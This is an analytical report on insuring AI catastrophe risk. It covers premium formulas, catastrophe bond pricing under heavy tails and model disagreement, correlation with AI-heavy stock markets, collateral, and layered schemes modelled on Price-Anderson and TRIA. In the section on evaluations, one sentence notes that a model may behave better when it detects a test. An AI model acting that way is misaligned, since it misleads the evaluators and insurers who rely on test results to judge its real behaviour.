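Developers can run more tests in a day than an insurer sees claims in a decade. Trout and colleagues propose using the results as "quasi-actuarial data" in a formula for ordinary AI policies:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, which insurers can estimate partly from red teaming, where testers try to make a system do damage. They estimate probability from performance evaluations, which simulate normal use and count failures. Exposure is how much the client uses the system. The next three terms adjust for the system's design and safeguards, the client's industry, and the chance that one fault hits many clients at once.

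Suppose an incident costs $2 million on average, the chance of one is 0.5% per million uses, and a hospital uses the system 4 million times a year. The expected annual loss is $40,000. After multiplying by 0.9 for good safeguards, 1.2 for medicine and 1.5 for accumulation, and adding a profit margin of 10% of the premium, the insurer charges $72,000. Without the accumulation adjustment, the premium would be $48,000, so the adjustment adds $24,000 that could pay for a catastrophe bond.

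Evaluations describe the current version of a particular system, whereas claims data describe an average of older ones. Evaluations also provide the large samples that the loss history lacks. If the hospitals' triage assistant handled 100,000 simulated patients without a serious error, the zero-event formula would put its error rate below 0.003% per patient, with 95% confidence. Hospitals that treated 5 million patients a year could still see up to 150 serious errors annually.

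That calculation assumes the simulated patients resemble the real ones. The triage assistant underrated one class of symptoms, and a million clean tests would not have revealed this if the testers had left those symptoms out. A model may also behave better when it detects a test.

Evaluations of a single system are also little help in estimating accumulation, the part of the risk a bond covers. Trout and colleagues suggest chaos testing, in which engineers feed one agent's corrupted output to others and watch whether the failure spreads. This could show how a failure passes between agents inside one company, but not how many of a reinsurer's clients would fail in the same week.

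Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% according to engineering reports, and cyber insurers give up to 25% off for excellent security. Evaluations could support similar price differences between AI systems before anyone knows the right average price, but investors in a bond need the average price too.

### Incident reports

New laws will add some real events to the evidence. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. These reports could reveal near misses that companies would otherwise not disclose. The laws focus on severe dangers at the developers themselves, so they would probably not have required anyone to report the triage assistant's wrong advice.

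Incident counts are hard to turn into rates without data on usage. If reported incidents double while use of AI triples, reported incidents per use fall by a third. Trout and colleagues want model providers to share usage data with insurers for this reason. They also note that public incident databases rarely include costs.

Insurers would learn the costs of AI losses from claims, but Zhu warns that they may lose this evidence by filing early AI claims under general cyber or professional liability headings. Claims data can also take a year or more to reach the people who set prices.

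### Heavy tails

A modeller with records of smaller AI losses could try to extrapolate to larger ones. The result depends on how quickly the probability falls as losses grow. A common assumption is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss above x is

P(loss > x) = P(loss > u) × (u/x)^α

Here u is a loss size for which the modeller has some data, and α describes the tail. A loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely if α = 2 but only ten times less likely if α = 1, so a lower α means a heavier tail.

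Suppose the reinsurer has an AI loss above $50 million in 20% of years. The table extends this to its $500 million attachment point.

| α | Chance of a loss above $500 million | Expected loss of the $100 million bond | Reinsurer's average yearly loss above $500 million, with no upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.17% | $1 million |
| 1.5 | 0.6% | 0.55% | $6.3 million |
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.8% | Infinite |
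| 0.8 | 3.2% | 2.9% | Infinite |

When α is 1, losses between $500 million and $1 billion add about $6.9 million to the yearly average. Losses between $1 billion and $2 billion are half as likely but twice as large, so they add another $6.9 million. Every further doubling adds the same amount, so the average grows without limit. The world's wealth limits real losses, but the average would depend almost entirely on where that limit lies.

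The bond avoids this problem because its investors do not cover losses above $600 million. Their expected loss, as a share of principal, cannot exceed the probability of attachment, however heavy the tail.

The cap does not make the price accurate. The bond's expected loss in the table varies almost 18-fold with α, although every row starts from the same record of smaller losses. With so few losses to fit, a modeller could not confidently say which row's α is right.

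### When models disagree

Suppose three modelling firms, which investors trust equally, each estimate the yearly chance that an AI bond will trigger. If it triggers, investors lose their whole principal.

| Model | Yearly probability | Weight | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.2% | 1/3 | 0.07% |
| Middle | 1.0% | 1/3 | 0.33% |
| Pessimistic | 5.0% | 1/3 | 1.67% |
| Combined | | | 2.07% |

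The expected loss is about twice the middle estimate, and four-fifths of it comes from the pessimistic model. If investors moved half of that model's weight to the other two, split between them, the expected loss would fall to 1.33%. If they ignored the pessimistic model, it would fall to 0.6%. A sponsor that wants a lower price should therefore pay for work that tests the pessimistic model, since making the optimistic one more precise would hardly change the expected loss.

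New experience would change the combined expected loss slowly, unless the bond paid out. After three years without a payout, investors should trust the pessimistic model a little less, and the combined expected loss would fall from 2.07% to 1.93%. After ten such years it would be 1.65%. A single payout in the first year would raise it to 4.2%, because a payout is much more likely under the pessimistic model than under the others.

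### What underwriters charge for not knowing

An investor with just one AI bond could argue that the differences between the three models don't matter, because the chance of losing the principal next year is 2.07% whether each model gives that figure or the three average to it.

The disagreement matters to an investor with many such bonds. Consider a portfolio of twenty bonds that would fail independently if the true probability were known. If every model gave 2.07%, the chance of losing three or more bonds in a year would be 0.8%. With the three models that disagree, it would be about 2.5%, because if the pessimistic model is right, its higher probability applies to all twenty bonds. Buying more AI bonds cannot diversify away a shared error, so some extra charge for uncertainty is rational.

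In experiments reported in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) found that American insurers charged more for a risk when its probability was ambiguous than when they knew it. The experiments covered two kinds of ambiguity. In one, experts agreed on a range of probabilities but not on a single figure. In the other, each group of experts gave a precise figure, but the figures differed. For floods and hurricanes, insurers charged more when experts conflicted than when they agreed on a range, but this difference was weaker for fire.

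An AI bond is closer to the flood and hurricane cases, since one event can produce many claims. A sponsor might therefore get a better price by asking its modellers to agree on a range of 0.2% to 5% than by showing investors three rival reports. However, bond investors may price risk differently from insurers, and insurers lose no money if they quote the wrong price in an experiment.

*Ambiguity and insurance*, a working paper from the London School of Economics, offers a reason for the higher prices. It models a reinsurer that wants profit but must keep its chance of ruin low. If estimates of that chance vary widely, a cautious reinsurer generally holds at least as much capital as it would if they agreed, and charges clients for any extra. A catastrophe bond cannot add capital in this way because its collateral already equals the full cover, so cautious investors have to demand a higher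 spread or buy less of the bond.

Neither source gives a charge that a designer could copy into an AI bond, but cyber bonds provide a rough one. The riskiest class of Beazley's December 2025 bond paid a spread of 10.5% for an expected loss of 2.05%. In the following quarter, the average bond paid 4.42 points above its expected loss. Subtracting Beazley's expected loss and that 4.42-point average from its spread leaves about 4 points, a fair estimate of what investors charged for the novelty and uncertainty of cyber risk.

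That charge has fallen since the first cyber bonds, but AM Best doubts that it has disappeared, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. The agency thinks part of the fall may reflect how openly Beazley and Chubb explained their portfolios and models to investors, and that new sponsors could get different results. An AI sponsor would be new and have a weaker model, so it should expect to pay more than 4 points.

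| | Same charge as cyber | 1.5 times cyber | Twice cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Cost of capital (mid-2026 average) | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Uncertainty charge | 4.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Spread | 9.8% | 11.8% | 13.8% |
| Multiple | 4.7 | 5.7 | 6.7 |

The middle column is the most plausible, although the factor of 1.5 is a guess. None of the columns includes an extra charge for the risk that an AI catastrophe coincides with a fall in share prices.

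### Checking the estimate of 10% to 14%

Reti and Weil reach almost the same range by a different route. They assume an expected loss of 2% and a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6, then calculate the yearly payment as

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

Reti and Weil support the multiple with data from Artemis, which they read as showing a historical range of roughly 2 to 5, with higher values for new or poorly modelled risks. But Artemis divides the whole spread by the expected loss, so its multiple already includes the expected loss that they add separately. By this definition, which is the usual one, their bond has a multiple of 5 to 7. A multiple of 4 to 6 defined this way would give a spread of 8% to 12%, and the $50 million a year they expect from developers would support $417 million to $625 million of cover instead of $357 million to $500 million.

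The mistake does little harm to the result. A multiple of 5 to 7 is well above the average for natural catastrophe bonds but within the range of 5.1 to 8.5 that Beazley paid for its three classes. The weaker point is the 2%, for which Reti and Weil give no calculation. They describe the true probability as highly uncertain, yet their formula multiplies any error in it:

| Expected loss | Reti and Weil's formula | Expected loss plus a fixed 9.7 points |
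|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% to 7% | 10.7% |
| 2% | 10% to 14% | 11.7% |
| 5% | 25% to 35% | 14.7% |

The last column adds the cost of capital and the middle uncertainty charge from the previous table. The two methods agree at 2% and diverge elsewhere. The fixed charge is probably more accurate for a risky bond. Hestia Re's riskiest notes, with an expected loss of 13.09%, paid about 13 points above that loss, whereas a multiple of 5 would have given a spread of 65%. The charge grows with risk, but more slowly than the formula implies.

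A price that satisfies investors may still be too high for the sponsor. At 11.8%, the reinsurer would pay $11.8 million a year for $100 million of cover. If each policy brought in $24,000 for accumulation, as in the hospital example, the reinsurer would need that amount from about 490 policies to pay for the cover.

The reinsurer could also keep the risk. Suppose its shareholders want a 10% return, and the AI losses are so unlike its other risks that it needs to hold only $50 million of capital against them. Keeping the layer would cost $5 million for capital plus about $2.1 million in expected losses, or about $7.1 million a year, much less than the bond. If it needed the full $100 million of capital, the cost would be about $12.1 million, slightly more than the bond. The bond therefore makes sense mainly for a reinsurer that has already taken on as much AI risk as its board allows.

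### One year, three years or yearly resets

The price of a three-year bond has to include a guess about AI models that developers have not yet built. Suppose the bond's expected loss is 2% in the first year and would double each year if the terms stayed the same, and that investors charge 10 percentage points on top of the expected loss.

| Year | Expected loss on unchanged terms | New one-year bond, or yearly reset of the spread | Fixed three-year spread | Attachment point if resets hold the expected loss at 2% |
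|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 12% | 14.7% | $500 million |
| 2 | 4% | 14% | 14.7% | $1.05 billion |
| 3 | 8% | 18% | 14.7% | $2.14 billion |

With one-year bonds, nobody has to predict the risk far ahead. The sponsor pays more only if the risk rises, and less if better safeguards reduce it. But the sponsor has to pay lawyers and modellers every year, and it may find no buyers after a frightening incident, when it most wants cover.

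A fixed three-year spread removes that danger. In the example, it costs the same in total as three one-year bonds because investors predicted the growth in risk correctly. In practice, they would charge extra for the chance that the risk grows faster than they expect. If the risk stays at 2%, the sponsor overpays by 2.7 points every year.

A yearly reset can change either the spread or the attachment point, and the choice matters more for AI than for hurricanes. If the contract resets the spread, the sponsoring reinsurer keeps its cover and pays the current price. If it resets the attachment point to hold the expected loss at 2%, the spread stays at 12%, but the reinsurer must bear larger losses before the bond pays. In the last column, which assumes a heavy tail with α = 1, the reinsurer would have to lose more than $2 billion by the third year before the bond paid, four times what it planned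 for.

Either kind of reset gives whoever runs the model great power, because a change in the modeller's opinion could raise the spread by several points even if no AI system had changed. The contract should name an independent firm to run the model, specify what evidence it must use and cap the yearly increase. If the modelled risk rises beyond the cap, investors could be allowed to leave at the end of the year.

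Zhu would postpone the problem by relying at first on quota-share reinsurance and cover for a year's total losses. In a quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of an insurer's premiums and losses, so no one has to price a remote layer. But the reinsurer takes on any mistake in the original premiums, and it still has to decide how much of a catastrophe it can bear.

A one-year private deal like Beazley's first cyber bond is the better choice for a first AI bond. Once investors have seen two or three sets of model results, the sponsor could move to a three-year bond with a capped annual spread reset. A fixed three-year price would make sense only if the modellers' estimates had stopped changing much from one generation of AI to the next.

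## Testing whether investors would buy and the money would be there

Investors would probably buy a first AI catastrophe bond of around $100 million, but they would want a higher return because the same disaster could also reduce the value of their shares. The extra return would be one or two percentage points a year for most AI failures, and nearly four for a catastrophe that halved share prices. The cash in the trust account should survive a financial crisis, although a disputed claim could freeze it for years.

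### Why investors like hurricane bonds

A pension fund that owns shares and corporate bonds can lose money on both in a recession. Hurricanes do not follow the business cycle, so a hurricane bond usually keeps paying. The Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018) lists this independence from the business cycle as one of the bonds' two main attractions, along with high returns.

Since 2002, catastrophe bonds have made money in nearly 90% of months, according to the CFA Institute (2025). They were also unscathed when American tariff announcements sent markets down in April 2025 (Claims Journal, *Cat Bonds Linked to Wildfires Lose 'Once Untouchable' Status*, 2025).

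One exception, the Chicago Fed points out, is a major earthquake near San Francisco, which could cause both large losses on catastrophe bonds and a sharp fall in share prices. In this respect, a severe AI catastrophe would resemble that earthquake more than a hurricane.

### How the bonds behaved in 2008 and 2020

Carayannopoulos and Perez (2015), in *Diversification through Catastrophe Bonds*, compared weekly returns on an index of catastrophe bonds with those on American corporate bonds and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A correlation of 0 means two returns show no tendency to move together, and 1 means they move perfectly together.

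| Period | Correlation with the S&P 500 | Correlation with corporate bonds |
|---|---|---|
| January 2002 to November 2007 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| December 2007 to May 2009 (recession) | 0.252 | 0.475 |
| June 2009 to October 2013 | 0.058 | 0.092 |

The correlation between catastrophe bonds and the S&P 500 rose in the crisis, but the effect on bond prices was small. Even in January 2010, when the effect was strongest, a 10% fall in the S&P 500 went with a fall of only about 0.14% in the catastrophe bonds.

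The correlation stayed near zero for the first nine months of the recession and rose only after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. At the time, a bank usually promised to make up any shortfall in a bond's collateral, under a contract called a total return swap. Lehman had made that promise for four bonds. Hurricane Ike also struck that month, but Carayannopoulos and Perez doubt that it was the main cause of the rise. Katrina had cost insurers more than three times as much but had moved the correlation far less.

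In March 2020, funds that invest in many kinds of assets were short of cash and sold catastrophe bonds because they could still find buyers for them, and more than $2 billion of the bonds traded that month, according to Fortune (2020). Artemis' *Covid-19 cat bond sell-off drove ILS fund Index negative in March* reported that prices fell by 2.36%. Funds that held only catastrophe bonds lost 1.39% on average, while funds that also held private reinsurance contracts lost 0.10%, but mainly because managers had no market price for those contracts and no insured loss to record.

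These small losses are only weak evidence about an AI bond, because the event that caused the market to fall in each crisis did not trigger ordinary catastrophe bonds. The World Bank's pandemic notes are a closer precedent, because COVID-19 both brought share prices down in March 2020 and triggered the notes. Investors in the riskier class lost all their principal in April.

### How much investors already depend on AI

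Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counted 41 AI-related companies that made up 48.68% of the S&P 500's value in October. The list is broad and includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment, but even a much narrower list would show that the index depends heavily on AI.

The institutions that buy catastrophe bonds own many of these shares. Bloomberg examined more than 70 pension funds and found that technology companies made up about 44% of their shareholdings, or $610 billion, according to *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Technology is also the largest sector in the shareholdings of hedge funds and insurers. Holding corporate bonds instead only partly reduces this exposure, because technology companies had sold $296 billion of investment-grade debt by mid-October, more than any other industry outside finance.

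Investors who buy shares with borrowed money often have to sell when prices drop, which could deepen the fall. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) found that such borrowing had increased.

Not every AI failure that triggers a bond would move the market. The $580 million the reinsurer owes for the twenty hospital groups is tiny compared with an index that has gained almost $32 trillion since ChatGPT's release. Governments' reactions could matter more than the claims. After the November 2026 midterm elections, American shares fell sharply because investors feared that newly elected Democrats would slow the building of data centres. By November 6 the sell-off had halted trading in Seoul and pushed Tokyo and Taipei into bear markets, meaning falls of at least 20% from their peaks. A government that suspended a widely used model after a disaster could cause a similar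 or worse fall.

### What the correlation adds to the price

Investors value a dollar more when they have lost money elsewhere. Let p be the yearly chance that the bond loses all its principal, and let k be the value of a dollar in that event compared with a normal year. An investor who puts $1 into the bond receives the spread s either way, but loses the $1 with probability p. The spread is fair when its value equals the value of the possible loss:

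s × [(1 − p) + k × p] = k × p

s = kp / (1 − p + kp)

The collateral's own earnings drop out because the investor could have them without buying the bond. If p is 2% and k is 3, then

s = 0.06 / (0.98 + 0.06) = 5.8%

If k were 1, as for a typical hurricane, the fair charge would be 2%, the same as the expected loss. The coincidence with a market crash therefore adds 3.8 points. (If the contract paid no spread in a year with a loss, the fair charge would be 6.1%.)

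A value of 3 implies a very bad year. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar rises as wealth falls, according to

k = (1 − d)^(−γ)

where d is the share of wealth lost and γ measures dislike of risk. The table uses γ = 3, a moderate value.

| Fall in the investor's wealth | k | Fair charge for a 2% chance of total loss | Added by the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 2.0% | 0 points |
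| 10% | 1.4 | 2.7% | 0.7 points |
| 20% | 2.0 | 3.8% | 1.8 points |
| 31% | 3.0 | 5.8% | 3.8 points |
| 50% | 8.0 | 14.0% | 12.0 points |

A fund with 62% of its money in shares would lose 31% of its wealth if share prices halved and its other assets held their value. Few events that would cost one reinsurer $500 million would cause the fund such a large loss, so one or two points is a more reasonable charge for the reinsurer's bond. The full 3.8 points would suit a bond that paid only after a national disaster.

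Adding these charges to the earlier middle estimate of 11.8%, which left out this risk, gives a spread of roughly 13% to 14% for the reinsurer's bond and 15.6% for the national disaster bond. These totals may be slightly too high. The 11.8% estimate came from the spreads on cyber bonds, which may already include some payment for the same risk because a large cyberattack could also depress share prices.

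### Betting against technology shares

Reti and Weil acknowledge that an AI catastrophe would probably lower the value of AI companies. They suggest that investors could hold the bond and bet against technology shares, so a gain on that bet would offset the loss on the bond. They don't estimate what this would cost.

Suppose an investor owns $10 million of an AI bond with a 15.6% spread and expects AI shares to fall by 30% in a catastrophe. To gain $10 million from that fall, the investor must sell short $33.3 million of shares, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later. If AI shares return an average of 4 percentage points a year more than cash, the short position costs about $1.33 million a year.

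| Average yearly result | Amount |
|---|---|
| Spread received | +$1,560,000 |
| Expected loss on the bond | −$200,000 |
| Cost of the short position | −$1,330,000 |
| Left for the investor | +$30,000 |

The investor would earn only 0.3% more than the collateral yields. The hedge would add a new risk, because a 30% rise in AI shares would cost the investor $10 million, as much as the catastrophe would. As prices rose, the investor's broker would demand cash as security, and the investor could not use the money in the bond to provide it.

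Put options limit that danger. They give the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so the most the buyer can lose is the cost of the option. Suppose a one-year option to sell at 20% below today's price costs 2% of the value of the shares. After a 30% fall it pays 10% of that value, so to receive $10 million the investor needs options on $100 million of shares, which cost $2 million a year, more than the whole spread. After a 50% crash the same option pays 30%, so options on about $33 million of shares would be enough, at about $670,000 a year. Options are therefore a more practical hedge against an extreme crash than against a moderate one.

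Timing is also a problem. Share prices react within hours, but the Chicago Fed calculates that bonds based on the sponsor's own losses take an average of two to three years to pay out. Shares could recover in the meantime, and an investor who kept the short position open would lose the gain before the bond's loss was final. In the hospital case, the errors built up unnoticed for months, and AI shares might never have fallen much, especially if the faulty model's customers moved to a rival developer.

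The market for technology shares is easily large enough for such trades. Hedging $500 million of bonds against a 30% fall would require a short position of about $1.7 billion, while Nvidia alone is worth around $5 trillion. But whoever buys the shares or sells the options then bears the loss from an AI crash. Anyone who sells crash protection will charge for it, so hedging can't eliminate the extra cost of a correlated bond. It could lower that cost only if the other party owned few AI shares and could bear the loss more easily than the bond's investors.

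### Following the collateral through a crisis

The four Lehman bonds show how collateral can fail. Before 2008, trust accounts often held mortgage-backed securities and other assets that matured years after the bonds did, and few contracts required regular reports on their value. When Lehman failed, nobody was left to make up the shortfall in those four accounts. According to Insurance Insider ILS, bonds with Lehman as swap provider made up only about 4% of a $13.5 billion market, yet investors stopped buying new catastrophe bonds altogether. The reinsurer SCOR reopened the market in February 2009 with a $200 million deal, according to Insurance Journal's *Cat Bond Market Still Seeking Collateral Solution* (2009).

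Artemis' *The death of the total return swap* describes how sponsors have since replaced most swaps with money market funds that buy short-term US government debt. This removes the dependence on one bank. A trustee could easily sell $100 million of these holdings in most crises, because frightened investors tend to buy government debt. An AI bond should use the same arrangement, and its contract should bar the trust account from holding technology companies' shares or debt.

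Even if the collateral is sound, the trustee needs a working custodian bank and payment system to sell the fund's units and send the cash. In the Lloyd's scenario of an attack on a major payments system, a bond could trigger correctly and still pay nothing until engineers had restored the system. A fund for emergency repairs could not wait that long, so its designer might split the collateral between custodians in different countries and agree in advance on a manual procedure for payment.

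Disputes can hold up the money for much longer than a technical failure can. After an event that might trigger the bond, the SPV usually keeps the principal past the maturity date until the loss is clear. A small judgement can also change how much investors lose, as happened with Mariah Re, a $100 million bond from 2010 that covered American tornado losses above $825 million. In October 2011 the modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated the losses at $836.6 million, which would have cost investors $11.6 million. Four weeks later the firm reclassified one Kansas storm as having hit a metropolitan area. This raised the estimate to $954.6 million, and investors lost all their principal.

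The delay itself should add little to a fair price. Suppose the SPV holds the principal for two and a half years and then returns it, paying only the collateral's earnings in between. Investors would miss out on the 3.74 points a year that an average bond paid above its expected loss in mid-2026, or about 9.4% of their principal over the whole delay. In the earlier example of a trigger that freezes money until a court rules, false alarms like this occur in 1.26% of years, so the average cost is about 0.12 points a year.

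For a fund manager, a freeze is more serious than this average suggests. If clients ask for their money back while the AI bond is frozen, the manager has to sell hurricane bonds to pay them, which leaves the remaining clients with a larger share of the frozen bond. An AI bond that pays according to liability claims is therefore a poor fit for a fund that lets clients leave every week, and better suited to one that locks up their money for several years.

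### Reinsurers in the same crisis

The same market fall would hit reinsurers, which do not keep a separate trust account for each promise. They own shares, insure data centres and carry silent AI cover. Swiss Re's *More correlated and concentrated insurance risks* warns that one disruption to a shared power grid, network or supplier could produce claims from several clients under several kinds of policy. More than 40% of current and planned American data centre capacity is in Texas and Virginia.

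Suppose an AI-assisted attack damages a power grid and a data centre, shuts down hospitals and sets off a crash in AI shares. The table applies invented losses to the hypothetical reinsurer with $10 billion of capital, which set itself a $105 million limit for AI. The reinsurer holds $2.5 billion of shares, half of them in AI-related companies.

| Source of loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI policies that the reinsurer chose to cover | $105 million |
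| Silent AI cover | $400 million |
| Data centre policies | $150 million |
| AI-related shares, down 40% | $500 million |
| Other shares, down 20% | $250 million |
| Total | $1,405 million |

The total is more than 13 times the AI limit, and over half of it comes from investments. It would use up the roughly $1 billion in surplus the reinsurer holds above S&P's strictest test and put the reinsurer's rating at risk.

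A sponsor should therefore value collateral more highly for AI than for hurricanes. Cover from another reinsurer may be cheaper, but that reinsurer would be in the same crisis. The sponsor would also value a dollar more during the crisis, so it could reasonably pay something for cover that pays out then. If a dollar were worth three times as much to the sponsor as in a normal year, a 2% chance of payment would be worth 5.8% a year to it, just as it would to investors. Both sides gain most from the trade when the investors own few AI shares.

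### Catastrophes after which money is worthless

The pricing formula also shows when catastrophe bonds stop being useful. If a disaster killed nearly everyone or destroyed the economy, a dollar would buy nothing, so k would be zero. Investors would not ask to be compensated for losing money they could never spend, and a payout would not help the sponsor either.

If x is the yearly chance of such a disaster, the fair charge becomes

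s = kp / (1 − p − x + kp)

With p at 2% and k at 3, the fair charge is 5.8% for an investor who believes x is zero and 6.4% for one who believes x is 10%. The charge rises slightly only because the second investor is less likely to get to spend the spread. An investor who thought extinction impossible but put k at 3.3 would also ask for about 6.4%, so nobody could learn the market's view of extinction from the bond's price.

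Reti and Weil argue that cheaper cover for safer developers would make extinction-level events less likely, as well as insured ones. That could be true if the same precautions prevent both, but investors would have no financial reason to check whether they do. A safety index that investors trusted to predict insured losses might leave out precautions that matter only for preventing extinction.

The limit depends more on whether institutions still function than on the number of deaths. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet banks and courts kept working and money could still buy vaccines. A bond could help after an engineered pandemic of that severity. After a disaster that closed the banks for months, the bond could help only if someone could still collect and spend the money.

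### What fund managers say and do in 2026

Investors have plenty of money for insurance risk. Their allocations to catastrophe bonds and similar investments rose by 18% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Surge in Hedge Fund Money Transforms an Old Insurance Market* (2026). However, much of the talk about AI in this market concerns physical damage to data centres.

The most concrete plan comes from Euler ILS Partners, a fund manager run by former Credit Suisse bankers. Insurance Journal's *Ex-Credit Suisse Team Plans $1 Billion Fund for Data Center Insurance Risk* (2026) reported in April that Euler was seeking about $1 billion to take a fixed share of an insurer's data centre policies, with expected returns above 15%. The team did something similar for oil rigs after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. That vehicle covered about 200 rigs and, by the manager's account, returned between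 18% and 24% over two years before giving investors their capital back. In the same article, Joe Peiser of Aon predicted that a reinsurer would issue the first catastrophe bond for data centres within 12 months.

The broker Howden argued that capital markets suit natural disaster risk at data centres (Willard, 2026, *Capital markets, ILS well-structured to absorb data centre nat cat risks*). Michael Stahel of the fund manager LGT thought investors were well placed to supplement insurers' capacity (Willard, 2026, *ILS capital providers well positioned to complement re/insurers' data centre needs*). By December, speakers at an AM Best webinar still thought investors could absorb the exposure but saw problems with pricing and concentration (Willard, 2026, *ILS capital can absorb data centre exposures*).

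All of this is evidence that investors want to take on storm, fire and earthquake risk for a new type of building. Modellers already know how to estimate tornado damage in Texas. An investor who wants that risk may not want to cover a hospital's liability for faulty software. Many of the people predicting growth also earn fees from new deals.

Demand for cyber bonds is more relevant, because AI can cause the same kinds of loss. Brittany Baker of the modelling firm CyberCube said in Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026) that investors wanted more cyber risk than sponsors were offering. Sponsors had stayed away for most of the year because ordinary reinsurance was cheap. She expected AI to create opportunities for investors eventually, perhaps through a separate line of AI insurance, but described no current demand for one.

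Some fund managers are reluctant to add new perils. AXA IM Alts' *A more diverse ILS landscape* warns that cyber and terrorism bonds may bring "false diversification". These bonds spread the risk inside a catastrophe bond fund, but the fund's clients also own shares, which could fall after a large attack. The manager prefers to add new regions. The objection applies even more strongly to AI, because AI companies have a large weight in share indices. The bond's expected loss would not be an obstacle, since AXA IM Alts typically aims for 2% to 2.5% across a fund.

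Leadenhall Capital Partners, another manager, would consider the risk under certain conditions. Its chief executive, Luca Albertini, said that investing in cyber, AI and data centres requires the right fund structures (Willard, 2026, *Deploying ILS capital into cyber, AI, data centres requires right fund structures*). He is also wary of casualty risks, the liability claims that can take years to settle (Artemis, *Leadenhall cautious on ILS expansion into longer tailed & casualty risks*). The hospital reinsurer's bond would cover such claims. Etienne Schwartz of Twelve Securis expected reinsurers to push additional risks onto investors in 2026, but told Claims Journal that whether "we like it or not is a different question."

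No fund seems to have announced money specifically for harm done by AI models. But a first bond of $100 million would take only about 0.15% of the money now in catastrophe bonds, so a handful of specialist funds could buy it all. The $3 billion to $5 billion market that Reti and Weil hope for would take 4% to 7%, and managers with doubts like AXA's would have to invest too.

Before paying for a full deal, a sponsor could test demand cheaply by showing the same funds two draft bonds with equal expected losses, one covering outages at AI providers and the other covering liability for wrong answers. It would ask how much of each they would buy at several spreads. If the funds wanted only the outage bond, the sponsor would know that they were not yet willing to cover the liability, even if they were interested in other AI risks. In this example, liability is the sponsor's main worry.

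## Combining insurers, investors, industry pools and governments

Even if insurers, bond investors and AI developers all took part, a government would have to pay for most of the losses from a $100 billion AI catastrophe. In the example programme below, the private parties cover $21.5 billion, including $1 billion from a catastrophe bond. The government pays the other $78.5 billion, and would pay $79.5 billion without the bond. The bond is more useful to a pool of AI developers, because the pool would need cash just when its members were least able to raise it.

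### Who should hold each layer

Insurance programmes usually assign the first losses to the parties that can reduce the risk and the largest losses to those with the most money. An AI developer should keep the first part of any loss, because it decides how carefully to test a model. Insurers can hold the next layer, since they can inspect the developer and have staff to check claims. Bond investors suit the layer just above, because they cannot inspect the developer but their money is already in a trust account. A pool of developers can hold much more, because its members could pay over several years, and they would also have a reason to watch one another. The largest losses would fall to a government, since only a government can borrow hundreds of billions of dollars after a disaster.

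The United States and Britain already run layered schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism, on very different terms.

### Nuclear accidents: the Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage investment in nuclear power by capping what a plant's owner could owe the public. The current amounts appear in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). After a serious accident, payment would run as follows:

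1. The plant's insurers pay the first $500 million. Owners buy this cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, for an average of $1.5 million a year per site.
2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the next $15 billion, up to $158 million per reactor. They pay only after an accident.
3. If a court finds that this may not be enough, the owners pay a 5% surcharge, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
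4. Above that amount, Congress decides whether to provide more.

The Act specifies no source of funds for the top layer, so Trout and colleagues overstate the promise when they describe that layer as covered by the government. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 involved three reactors and caused over $90 billion of damage to the public. If a similar accident happened at one American site, liability would be limited to $47.8 billion, and victims would depend on Congress for the other $42 billion or more.

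Insurers can pay without waiting for an official declaration. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, and no accident since has exceeded the first layer of coverage. The second layer, which reactor owners fund, would pay more slowly. An owner owes at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years.

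Private insurers have stayed in the scheme but have not taken over much more of the risk. They offered $140 million of coverage per site in 1979. The figure was $300 million when *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 study by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the scheme, and it rose to $500 million in January 2024. Consumer prices have more than quadrupled since 1979, so the insurers' coverage is now slightly smaller in real terms.

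### Terrorism: the American scheme

The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers about $60 billion in today's money. Many then stopped offering terrorism cover, and Congress responded in 2002 by passing the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which was meant to last three years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026), insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the Treasury reimburses part of what they pay out.

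Under the U.S. Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, insurers first pay claims from an attack in the normal way. The Treasury Secretary then decides whether to certify the attack, which must have caused more than $5 million of insured losses. If certified losses for the year exceed $200 million, the Treasury pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible, which is 20% of the insurer's yearly premiums on the eligible kinds of insurance. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives a combined limit of $100 billion a year for insurers and the government.

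The Treasury charges nothing in advance. After an attack it must recover money through a surcharge on eligible commercial policies, including those of insurers that lost nothing. The amount is

recovery = 140% × (threshold − losses that insurers bore themselves)

The threshold is the total insured loss or an industry figure, whichever is lower. A Federal Register notice (2025) shows that the Treasury uses the industry figure to work out how much to recover, and that federal payments can start at much lower losses. PolicyRisk's *Government Sets $58 Billion Terrorism Insurance Threshold for 2026* puts the figure at $58.7 billion but, unlike the notice, describes it as what insurers keep before the government steps in.

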